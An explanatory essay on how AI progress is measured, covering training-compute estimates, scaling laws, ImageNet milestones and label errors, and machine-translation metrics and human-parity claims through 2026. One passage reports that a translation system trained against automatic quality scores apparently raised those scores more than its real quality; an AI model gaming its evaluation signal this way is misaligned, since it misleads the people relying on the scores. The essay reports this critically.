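# AI milestones as evidence of progress, and forecasts of compute, hardware cost and algorithmic efficiency

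## What do these trends measure?

People track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) through milestones and through trends in the resources behind them. Milestones are results widely taken to mark a new level of ability, such as a program matching human accuracy at recognising photographs or beating a champion at the board game Go. The resource trends cover the computation developers use to train a system, the price of the chips, and the efficiency of the methods. Both milestones and resources have advanced quickly since 2012, and forecasters have extended the resource trends to estimate what AI will be able to do and when. Whether these forecasts deserve trust depends first on what the trends measure.

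Nearly every system in this history is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on examples and changing the parameters a little at a time so that its answers improve. They then score it on a benchmark, a fixed test used to compare systems. It is hard to build a trend from outputs such as these scores. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that researchers report progress in percentages of correct answers, in BLEU (a score for translations) and in Elo (a rating for game players), which can't be converted into one another. Even within one unit, equal gains can represent different amounts of improvement. A rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% removes all but one error in 500, while a rise from 89% to 94% removes fewer than half.

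At least one input to AI progress is easier to count. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) lists three drivers of progress: better algorithms, more data, and more compute, meaning the computation available for training. OpenAI charted compute largely because the other two are hard to track, so compute is prominent in forecasts partly because it is easier to measure. OpenAI also noted that important results still come from modest amounts of compute.

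### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers that the computer stores in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. Multiplying a speed by a time gives an amount, just as kilowatts multiplied by hours give kilowatt-hours of energy. OpenAI used the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second kept up for a day:

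10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A count of FLOP covers only a computer's arithmetic. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cautions in a report on the computing power of the brain that memory and the speed of access to it matter too.

Training compute is the total number of operations in the final run that trains a model. OpenAI preferred this measure to the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre because it seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Training compute excludes earlier failed attempts and small experiments, so it understates how much computation a laboratory uses to develop a model.

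Developers seldom publish the number, but outsiders can estimate it in two ways. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, illustrates both.

The first way is to count operations from the network's design. Passing one image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication followed by an addition, hence two operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the total is three times the forward cost. The training set held 1.2 million images, and the network went through it 90 times:

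1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gives 0.0054, a gap small enough to be rounding.

The second way starts from the hardware. AlexNet's developers reported five to six days of training on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Each had a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. The estimate therefore includes a utilisation rate, the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves, which OpenAI assumed to be 33%:

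2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI's 2018 figure for AlexNet is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, within about 7% of the result from its other method. The two results were further apart for Neural Architecture Search, an automated method of searching for good network designs, at 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. For Google's translation system, OpenAI had to guess how much larger the commercial version's training run was than the published one. It knew only that the answer lay between 10 and 100 times, so it multiplied by the geometric mean, about 32. OpenAI said it aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. Its 2020 table of efficiency records is consistent with that margin, putting AlexNet at 3.1 teraflop/s-days, or 0.0031 petaflop/s-days, little more than half the 2018 figure.

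Estimators still use both methods. For language models, the operation count has shrunk to a rule of thumb. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads, and the backward pass again triples the cost:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula alongside the hardware method, because some duties under the EU's AI Act depend on a model's training compute. In one of their examples, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula also works well at larger scale. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵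 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

Secrecy causes more error in compute estimates than the formulas do. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of models, grades its figures by how far off they may be. *Estimation*, its guide to methods, defines a "confident" entry as having a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. When Epoch AI has very little information, it sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Any test of whether compute predicts scores has to exclude those entries to avoid circular reasoning.

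OpenAI, Epoch AI and the Commission all count every operation equally, however precise its numbers are. Chips typically run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, according to Erben and colleagues. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can therefore record about twice the compute from the same chips in the same time, though each operation is less precise.

### From money to compute

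Compute costs money, and the first of two identities that later sections rely on connects them:

training compute = money spent on the run × operations bought per dollar

The second term rises with price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys after adjusting for inflation. It also depends on how long and how fully the hardware is used, because a training run needs a total number of operations and price-performance measures only speed. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and runs for three years at 40% utilisation. It performs about 3.8 × 10²² operations in its life, or 1.3 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, ignoring electricity and all other costs beyond the chip itself. At that rate, a $10 million run gets 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cheaper chip, better utilisation or a longer working life would raise that figure.

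The identity is useful because its two terms have different causes. One depends on engineers and chip makers, and the other on how much a company is willing to spend, which can change much faster in either direction.

### From compute to performance

A scaling law links compute to results. It is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

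L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts (for a language model, the next token), and C is the input. No amount of input can bring the loss below L∞. Researchers fit the constants A and α to the data, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as the input grows.

Kaplan and colleagues established laws of this kind for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their exponents were small, at 0.076 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data. If we ignore the floor and assume that data is not the bottleneck, an exponent of 0.076 means that a model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower. Halving the loss would require a model some 9,000 times larger. Forecasters like scaling laws because loss falls predictably with scale, but each further gain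 requires many times more scale than the last. The law also predicts only loss, so it can't be used on its own to work out whether a model with a 16% lower loss could write a working program or prove a theorem.

Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in methods by tracking how much training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown, who both worked at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. On a chart of performance against compute, such an improvement moves the whole curve to the left, so the same performance takes less compute.

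The term "algorithmic efficiency" is a little misleading, because estimates of it usually compare whole models, and a newer model often has better training data as well as a better design. An Epoch AI essay uses the term "software progress" instead and suggests that data accounts for most of this progress.

The second identity combines the two sources of improvement:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

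OpenAI compared measuring effective compute to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a FLOP could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown made the first estimate of growth in effective compute. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise.

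Hernandez and Brown called their combined estimate, which multiplies a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency by a 300,000-fold increase in training compute, more speculative than the rest of their paper. It is meant to show how much compute a 2012-style system would have needed to reach 2018 abilities, given more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Nobody has run that experiment or could have afforded to. The 25 comes from small image classifiers, whereas the 300,000 comes from systems as different as AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for the largest systems, partly because their method doesn't count the advance that first makes an ability possible. Using a single efficiency factor also assumes that the curves of performance against compute are parallel for old and new methods. If the newer method has the steeper curve,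 its advantage grows with scale, and a gain measured on small models will be wrong for large ones.

### Growth rates

Most of these quantities have grown by a roughly constant percentage each year, and authors describe such growth in several interchangeable ways. If a quantity doubles every T months, then

annual growth factor = 2^(12/T)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
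| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 months | 11.6× | 1.06 | about 205,000× |
| 5.2 months | 5.0× | 0.70 | about 3,000× |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | 1,024× |
| 12 months | 2× | 0.30 | 32× |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 0.23 | 13× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | 5.7× |

The top row is the growth rate that OpenAI reported in 2018 for training compute, and the bottom row is the traditional pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. For example, estimates of 5.2 and 6 months imply growth over five years that differs by a factor of three.

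Since both identities are products, annual growth factors multiply. If training compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 2×, effective compute grows 8×, doubling every four months. Real figures roughly fit the first identity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49×. Their product is 5.2×, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training compute grows 5× a year. The match is partly luck, because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023 and the compute figure starts in 2020.

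Charts of these trends almost always use a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, and a bend means that the growth rate has changed. Rough estimates also distort the trend less on such a chart. If a quantity has grown 300,000-fold and the estimate for the last point is three times too high, the slope between the first and last points is only about 9% too steep. Errors that drift in one direction over time are a bigger problem. If developers disclose less each year and estimators consistently guess high, the line will be too steep but still look straight.

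Extending the line into the future assumes that whatever caused the past trend will continue and that the quantity measured will keep the same meaning. OpenAI attributed the growth it found mainly to researchers using and paying for more chips in parallel, and secondarily to better chips. It expected cost eventually to limit the number of chips and physics to limit their improvement, but a fitted line can't be used to predict when either will happen. The meaning of the quantity may also change. In 2018, training compute was a fair summary of the computation behind a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues argue that capability has since become less closely linked to compute in pre-training, the first phase of training on general data, because developers now also improve models by using data generated by other models and by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. There is also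 disagreement about which computation to count. The European Commission includes computation used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards, while Erben and colleagues would leave synthetic data out. That choice alone could lead two analysts to draw lines with different slopes for the same company's models over the same years.

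## What does image recognition show about progress?

Much of the evidence for steady progress in image recognition comes from a single contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, held every year from 2010 to 2017. Research teams entered programs that had to name the object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, such as red fox, stingray, hook and letter opener. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had online workers label them (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Every team could train on the same 1.2 million labelled images, and the organisers kept the labels of the test images secret.

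Each photograph has one official label, although many show several objects. The contest therefore allowed programs five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Later research usually uses top-1 error, the share for which the program's best guess doesn't match.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC Labs and partners | 28.2% |
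| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Russakovsky and colleagues report the figures up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts all eight years. Results from 2012 onwards are directly comparable because the classification data stayed the same, according to the ImageNet (2016) contest page. Earlier results are less comparable because the organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories. They changed 321 in 2011, dropping some whose objects were hard to locate, and 90 in 2012.

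### The 2012 jump

Before 2012, the leading image recognition programs used hand-designed stages to pick out features of an image and pass them to a classifier. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a deep convolutional network that learned its features from the images. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image to detect the same patterns everywhere, so it needs far fewer connections than a network that treats every position separately. A deep network has many layers; AlexNet had eight, with 60 million parameters.

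Neural networks of this general kind dated from the 1980s. The Toronto team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, attributes their earlier disappointing results to too little labelled data and far too little computation. ImageNet supplied over a million images, while most earlier labelled sets held tens of thousands, and two graphics chips supplied the computation. Design also mattered, because a simpler type of artificial neuron made training several times faster, and dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, helped stop AlexNet from memorising its examples.

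The team expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The contest's training set never grew, but the winning error still fell by another factor of seven between 2012 and 2017. Most of that improvement must have come from better designs, more computation and combining several networks in one entry. Other teams quickly switched to deep convolutional networks, which the vast majority of entries used in 2013 and almost all used in 2014.

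AlexNet cut the winning error rate by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points the year before. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* looked for a discontinuity, meaning a jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and did not find one. At 2.4 points a year, a fall of 9.4 points should take 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet came about 3 years early. The jump is worth 4 years if we expect error to fall by a constant percentage each year, and 6 years if we expect the number of images per mistake to rise by a constant amount.

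All three answers depend on one earlier interval, from 2010 to 2011, and the change of categories makes even that interval unreliable. The older methods may also have stalled, since the 2012 runner-up's error of 26.2% was slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. If the true earlier rate of progress was close to zero, AlexNet's jump was equivalent to far more than six years of progress at that rate. Comparing entries within 2012 is more reliable because it doesn't require a trend. On the same images, AlexNet's error was 9.8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

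### The human score

The common claim that computers overtook humans at recognising images in 2015 uses one person's top-5 error of 5.1% as the human figure.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same 1,500 images wrong. The other annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 test images and got 12.0% wrong. Even the first annotator's error rate is uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way, because it comes from a sample of 1,500 images.

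GoogLeNet and the better annotator made different kinds of mistakes. Of the annotator's errors, 37% involved fine distinctions, often between similar animals (the list has more than 120 breeds of dog), and another 24% came from forgetting that a category was on the list. Without those errors, the annotator's error rate would have been about 2%, which no program reached in the contest. GoogLeNet did well on breeds but poorly on small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings, toys or statues of things. None of the annotator's errors came from an object being small or appearing as a drawing.

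*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) reported the first published error rate below 5.1%, although the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet, which won the ImageNet contest later in 2015. The 2015 paper also warned that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. By the time of the contest, the threshold was no longer difficult to beat. ImageNet's official results list five teams that got below 5.1% using only the provided training data.

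AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020) estimates that programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only 3 more to reach that of a trained one. The human range was therefore narrow compared with the distance programs had already covered. Passing the 5.1% error rate shows that a program could sort photographs into these categories about as well as one well-practised person. That is a real achievement, but another person would have had a different error rate.

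### Retesting the classifiers

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning programs against the same ImageNet images for years, and some of the apparent progress might have come from fitting the peculiarities of those images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, using Flickr photographs from a similar period and giving online workers the same instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of classifiers on the new set.

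Every classifier did worse on the new images, in most cases by 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a version of ResNet from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the contest winners in 2013 and 2014, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because a sample of 10,000 images gives a margin of error of only about one point.

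The order of the models hardly changed, however, and a straight line predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older ones did, as the slope above 1 shows. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test images, newer models should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. An ImageNet score is therefore a decent guide to which of two classifiers is better, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a classifier will be right on other photographs, even very similar ones.

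Beyer and colleagues' *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) kept the original images and collected new labels for them, accepting more than one label where a picture showed several objects. Models that did better on the original labels still tended to do better on the new ones, but this link had weakened over time. The best recent models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Beyond that point, a higher score on the original labels may only mean that a model has become better at reproducing their mistakes. The ranking that Recht and colleagues found stable in 2019 was therefore becoming less informative among the best models, which are the ones that matter for judging whether progress continues.

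### The same results on different scales

Whether progress was speeding up or slowing down depends on the unit. Besides points of accuracy and the share of errors removed, a third option is the log-odds of success:

log-odds = ln(accuracy ÷ error)

Log-odds, the natural log of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, have no ceiling, unlike accuracy. A program that is right half the time scores 0. AlexNet, with 83.6% right and 16.4% wrong, scores ln(83.6/16.4) = 1.63, and the 2017 winner scores 3.77. The table gives each year's gain over the previous winner.

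| Year | Accuracy gained (points) | Share of errors removed | Log-odds gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 2.4 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 9.4 | 36% | 0.57 |
| 2013 | 4.7 | 29% | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 5.0 | 43% | 0.61 |
| 2015 | 3.1 | 47% | 0.66 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 16% | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 0.7 | 25% | 0.29 |

Measured in percentage points of accuracy, progress was by far the greatest in 2012 and nearly stopped after 2015. Measured by share of errors removed or in log-odds, it was greater in both 2014 and 2015 than in 2012, and AlexNet looks more like the start of a fast period than a single leap. The measures conflict most over 2016 and 2017, when the average gain was about a quarter of the 2011 gain in accuracy but about twice the 2011 gain in log-odds. These figures could be used to argue either that deep learning had slowed to below the pace of the methods it replaced or that it was still improving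 faster than they had.

I would not treat log-odds as the correct scale just because it has no ceiling. Near 100% accuracy, a few images can change the log-odds a lot. In ImageNet's official 2016 results, the best three teams were within about 0.05 percentage points of one another, or about 50 images in a test set of 100,000. If a noticeable share of the remaining errors come from faulty labels, log-odds will magnify the effect of those faults along with the progress.

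The choice of scale also affects the argument about overfitting. Between the original and the new test set, AlexNet lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy and the best model in Recht and colleagues' main table lost 10.7, which makes the newer model look more robust. But the newer model lost more in log-odds (0.62, against 0.50 for AlexNet), and its errors rose by 63%, compared with 29% for AlexNet. The stable ranking of models still counts against serious overfitting, but newer models hold up better only when the drop is measured in points of accuracy.

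### Image recognition in 2026

The contest dropped its classification track after 2017, but researchers still report ImageNet scores. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images, with suggestions from AI models. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category. About 12% had a wrong label, including 3.8% that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues had found wrong labels in only 0.3% of their sample, but they checked only the images that their annotator or GoogLeNet got wrong.

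These faults limit what a score can mean. The original label is correct for 91.4% of the photographs that contain a valid object, so a perfect viewer would get that score against the original labels if they also guessed the official object whenever there were several. EVA-02, a classifier trained for ImageNet, scores 91.3%, even though it gets about 3% of the correctly labelled images wrong. It can only make up the difference on the mislabelled images, which implies that it gives the official wrong answer for at least a third of them, presumably because the training labels contain similar mistakes.

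GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2026, scores 72.5% on the original labels, below the 78.3% of the 2015 ResNet. With the corrected labels, its score rises to 77.6%, still well behind EVA-02. But on single-category images whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%. GPT-5.4 is not specialized for these 1,000 categories, whose names often misdescribe their images. Since a leading model from 2026 scores below a network from 2015, ImageNet no longer measures general progress in vision. It is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems.

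Some of GoogLeNet's 2014 weaknesses have shrunk in newer models. Russakovsky and colleagues noted that people had an advantage over GoogLeNet when a picture contained readable text. GPT-5.4 scores 9 points higher on such pictures than on single-category images overall. Toys, drawings and other imitations still lower the accuracy of all ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, but only by 1 to 10 points.

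Image recognition models still have difficulty identifying objects without their surroundings. Volkov and colleagues cut every labelled object out of its photograph, producing 96,051 small pictures. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% on whole images to 58% on the cut-outs, and the best model in the comparison reached 71%. People also use surroundings to identify small objects, so a perfect score may not be possible, but a drop of 33 points suggests that EVA-02 depends heavily on the rest of the scene.

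Researchers have also built harder tests from ImageNet's categories, often by collecting images that existing models get wrong. This also collects mislabelled images, because a model that identifies one correctly is marked wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors by checking images on which two dissimilar models agreed. For ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, the models' shared answer contradicted the label 14.8% of the time, nearly six times the rate for comparable ImageNet images with corrected labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in another such set, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. This estimate is rough because it rests partly on one volunteer's judgement. If it is right, a model that identified every object in ImageNet-Hard correctly would score about 64%.

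## What does machine translation show about progress?

A sentence can have many correct translations, so researchers can't score machine translation by counting right answers, as they can with ImageNet, where each photograph has one official label. They had to invent measures of quality, and they have replaced them as systems improved. Most of the long-run record comes from WMT, an annual contest that began as a workshop in 2006 and is now the Conference on Machine Translation. Each year the organisers release new texts, teams submit translations, and people rate the results.

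### Scoring a translation

For years the standard measure of machine translation quality was BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2002). BLEU compares a system's output with a reference translation, usually by a person. It calculates the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Output shorter than the reference loses points. Scores run from 0 to 100.

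Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Tuesday after the vote" and a system writes "The minister resigned on Thursday after the vote". The output matches 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 four-word sequences:

(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.50

That sentence has the wrong day in it but gets a BLEU score of 50. "After the vote, the minister stepped down on Tuesday" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. These scoring errors partly average out over a whole test set, and BLEU takes almost no computation.

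Learned metrics are designed to avoid depending on exact words. COMET, from 2020, is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation. More recently, researchers have asked general-purpose language models to list a translation's errors and score it.

Automatic scores are useful only if they agree with human ratings, which can also be collected in several ways. WMT mostly uses Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark each error as minor or major and then score the passage from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters also assign each error to a category, and a formula converts the errors into a score. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes both as de facto gold standards.

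### From phrases to networks

Until the mid-2010s, the best translation systems were phrase-based. They divided a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in a table learned from translated texts, and used statistics to choose and order them. Sequence-to-sequence models replaced the table with two neural networks, one that converts the sentence into a list of numbers and one that generates the translation word by word. The Transformer, a 2017 design that now underlies most language models, relates every word directly to every other word, which makes training easier to spread over parallel chips.

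Researchers kept reporting results on WMT's 2014 test for years, so its BLEU scores allow a comparison across all these designs.

| System | Year | English→German | English→French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best phrase-based systems | 2014 | 20.7 | 37.0 |
| Sequence-to-sequence (five networks combined) | 2014 | – | 34.8 |
| Google's neural system (single model) | 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 |
| Transformer (large version) | 2017 | 28.4 | 41.8 |
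| Transformer with extra machine-translated training data | 2018 | 35.0 | 45.6 |

Machine translation had no equivalent of AlexNet. The first sequence-to-sequence network, in 2014, scored below the phrase-based record on English to French, and neural systems became clearly better only about two years later. The small steps in the table are also uncertain. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that common ways of splitting text into words before scoring could shift a result by as much as 1.8 points, about the gap between Google's system and the Transformer on English to French. The training compute needed to reach a given score changed more than the scores did, since the Transformer matched the 2014 network on English to French with 61 times less.

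Google also had people rate its 2016 system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, for the company's old phrase-based system, its new one and human translators. From English to Spanish, the new system closed 87% of the gap between the old system and the humans. From Chinese to English, it closed 60% of a larger gap. The same change of method therefore left some language pairs much closer to human quality than others.

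### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores that people give to machine and human translations of the same test set. Careless raters make parity easier to reach under this definition, because random scoring hides real differences.

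Microsoft used WMT's 2017 news test, about 2,000 sentences, and commissioned new professional translations for comparison. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated its translation from 0 to 100. The best system's translations and the professionals' both averaged close to 69. Microsoft limited its claim of parity to this language pair and type of text, and noted that a system at parity can still make errors.

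In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave Microsoft's translations to professional translators, who chose the better of two versions. They used only articles originally written in Chinese and showed the translations both as single sentences and as whole documents.

| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | Preferred human | No preference |
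| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 50% | 29% |

Every row except the first shows a significant difference. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same person or product two different names in one article. Readers notice this error only when they read the whole article, because each sentence looks fine by itself.

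Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the source of the test's text. Half of the Chinese text had been translated from English, which tends to make text simpler and closer to English in structure, and so easier to translate back. Raters ranked the human translations significantly higher on the half originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on the other half. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and separated human from machine work more clearly. The human translations contained mistakes, so the standard Microsoft's system had to meet was lower than "professional" suggests.

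The claim of parity held up for accuracy on isolated sentences, where even professionals reading the original Chinese had no significant preference for the human version. It did not hold up for translating news articles, and the choice of raters mattered more than it first appeared. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professionals re-rate top systems from WMT's 2020 contest using MQM, with access to the full documents. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' and put human translations clearly ahead. Some learned metrics matched the professionals' ratings better than the crowd workers did.

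### People and machines in the 2025 contest

By 2025 WMT had adopted most of what these critics asked for, including professional raters, whole documents, and texts originally written in the source language. But the test had become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) showed that in the 2024 contest the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that the top systems made hardly any errors translating from English to Spanish.

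*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers responded by choosing harder texts. They used a model to predict, from the source text alone, how well each document would be translated, and kept the documents with the lowest predictions. The English news texts were all opinion pieces, and the speech texts were automatic transcripts of online videos, with errors left in. People then rated translations of the passages on which systems differed most. The best system for a language often scored below 90.

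Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first or tied for first among machines in 14 of 16 language pairs. Human translations were available for 15 of the pairs. At least one machine ranked significantly above the human translation in nine of these. The human translation beat every machine in five, and tied with two machines from English to Korean. The table gives some of the ESA results. The last column shows the correlation between different raters' scores for the same translations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

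| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Rater correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English→Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 0.69 |
| English→Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 0.53 |
| English→Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 0.28 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 0.96 |
| English→Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 0.57 |
| English→Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 0.36 |
| English→Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 0.23 |
| Czech→German | 82.8 | 90.7 | one rater |

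The size of a language only partly predicts whether machines have passed people. They haven't in Icelandic and Estonian, which are small, but they also haven't in Japanese, which is large, and they have in Serbian, which is small. Some of the machine victories are also weak evidence. The Czech to German result depends on one person's taste, and the raters for English to Chinese barely agreed with one another. From English to Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6, which suggests that something was wrong with the translations or the ratings. Kocmi and colleagues add that their professional translators' work doesn't necessarily get the editing that published or legal translations do. However, the selection of texts may favour people if the model picked passages that are hard for machines in particular.

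Ranking the systems by automatic scores would have produced a different winner. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in every language pair but one, but human raters gave its English-to-Icelandic translations 63.2, against 77.6 for Gemini's. Its developers had used two automatic quality scores as the training signal, which probably raised its automatic scores more than the quality of its translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which reported the automatic results, had warned of a related bias that could rank systems too high if they use quality scores to choose among their own candidate translations.

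### The position in late 2026

WMT raised the difficulty again in 2026 and added languages with few speakers, including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere had people mark one system's errors on both the 2024 and the 2026 tests. For languages with plentiful training data, the 2024 test was nearly solved and the 2026 test was much harder, though the raters were not exactly the same people for both tests.

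Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares current models on most of the 2026 test, leaving out English to Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Language models scored the translations. The first column averages the scores of two judges, an older Qwen model and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is also one of the models being compared. The second column shows scores from a judge made by OpenAI. Every model tested except Hy-MT3 reasoned before answering.

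| Model | DeepSeek and Qwen judges | OpenAI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3 (largest version) | 85.6 | 81.1 |

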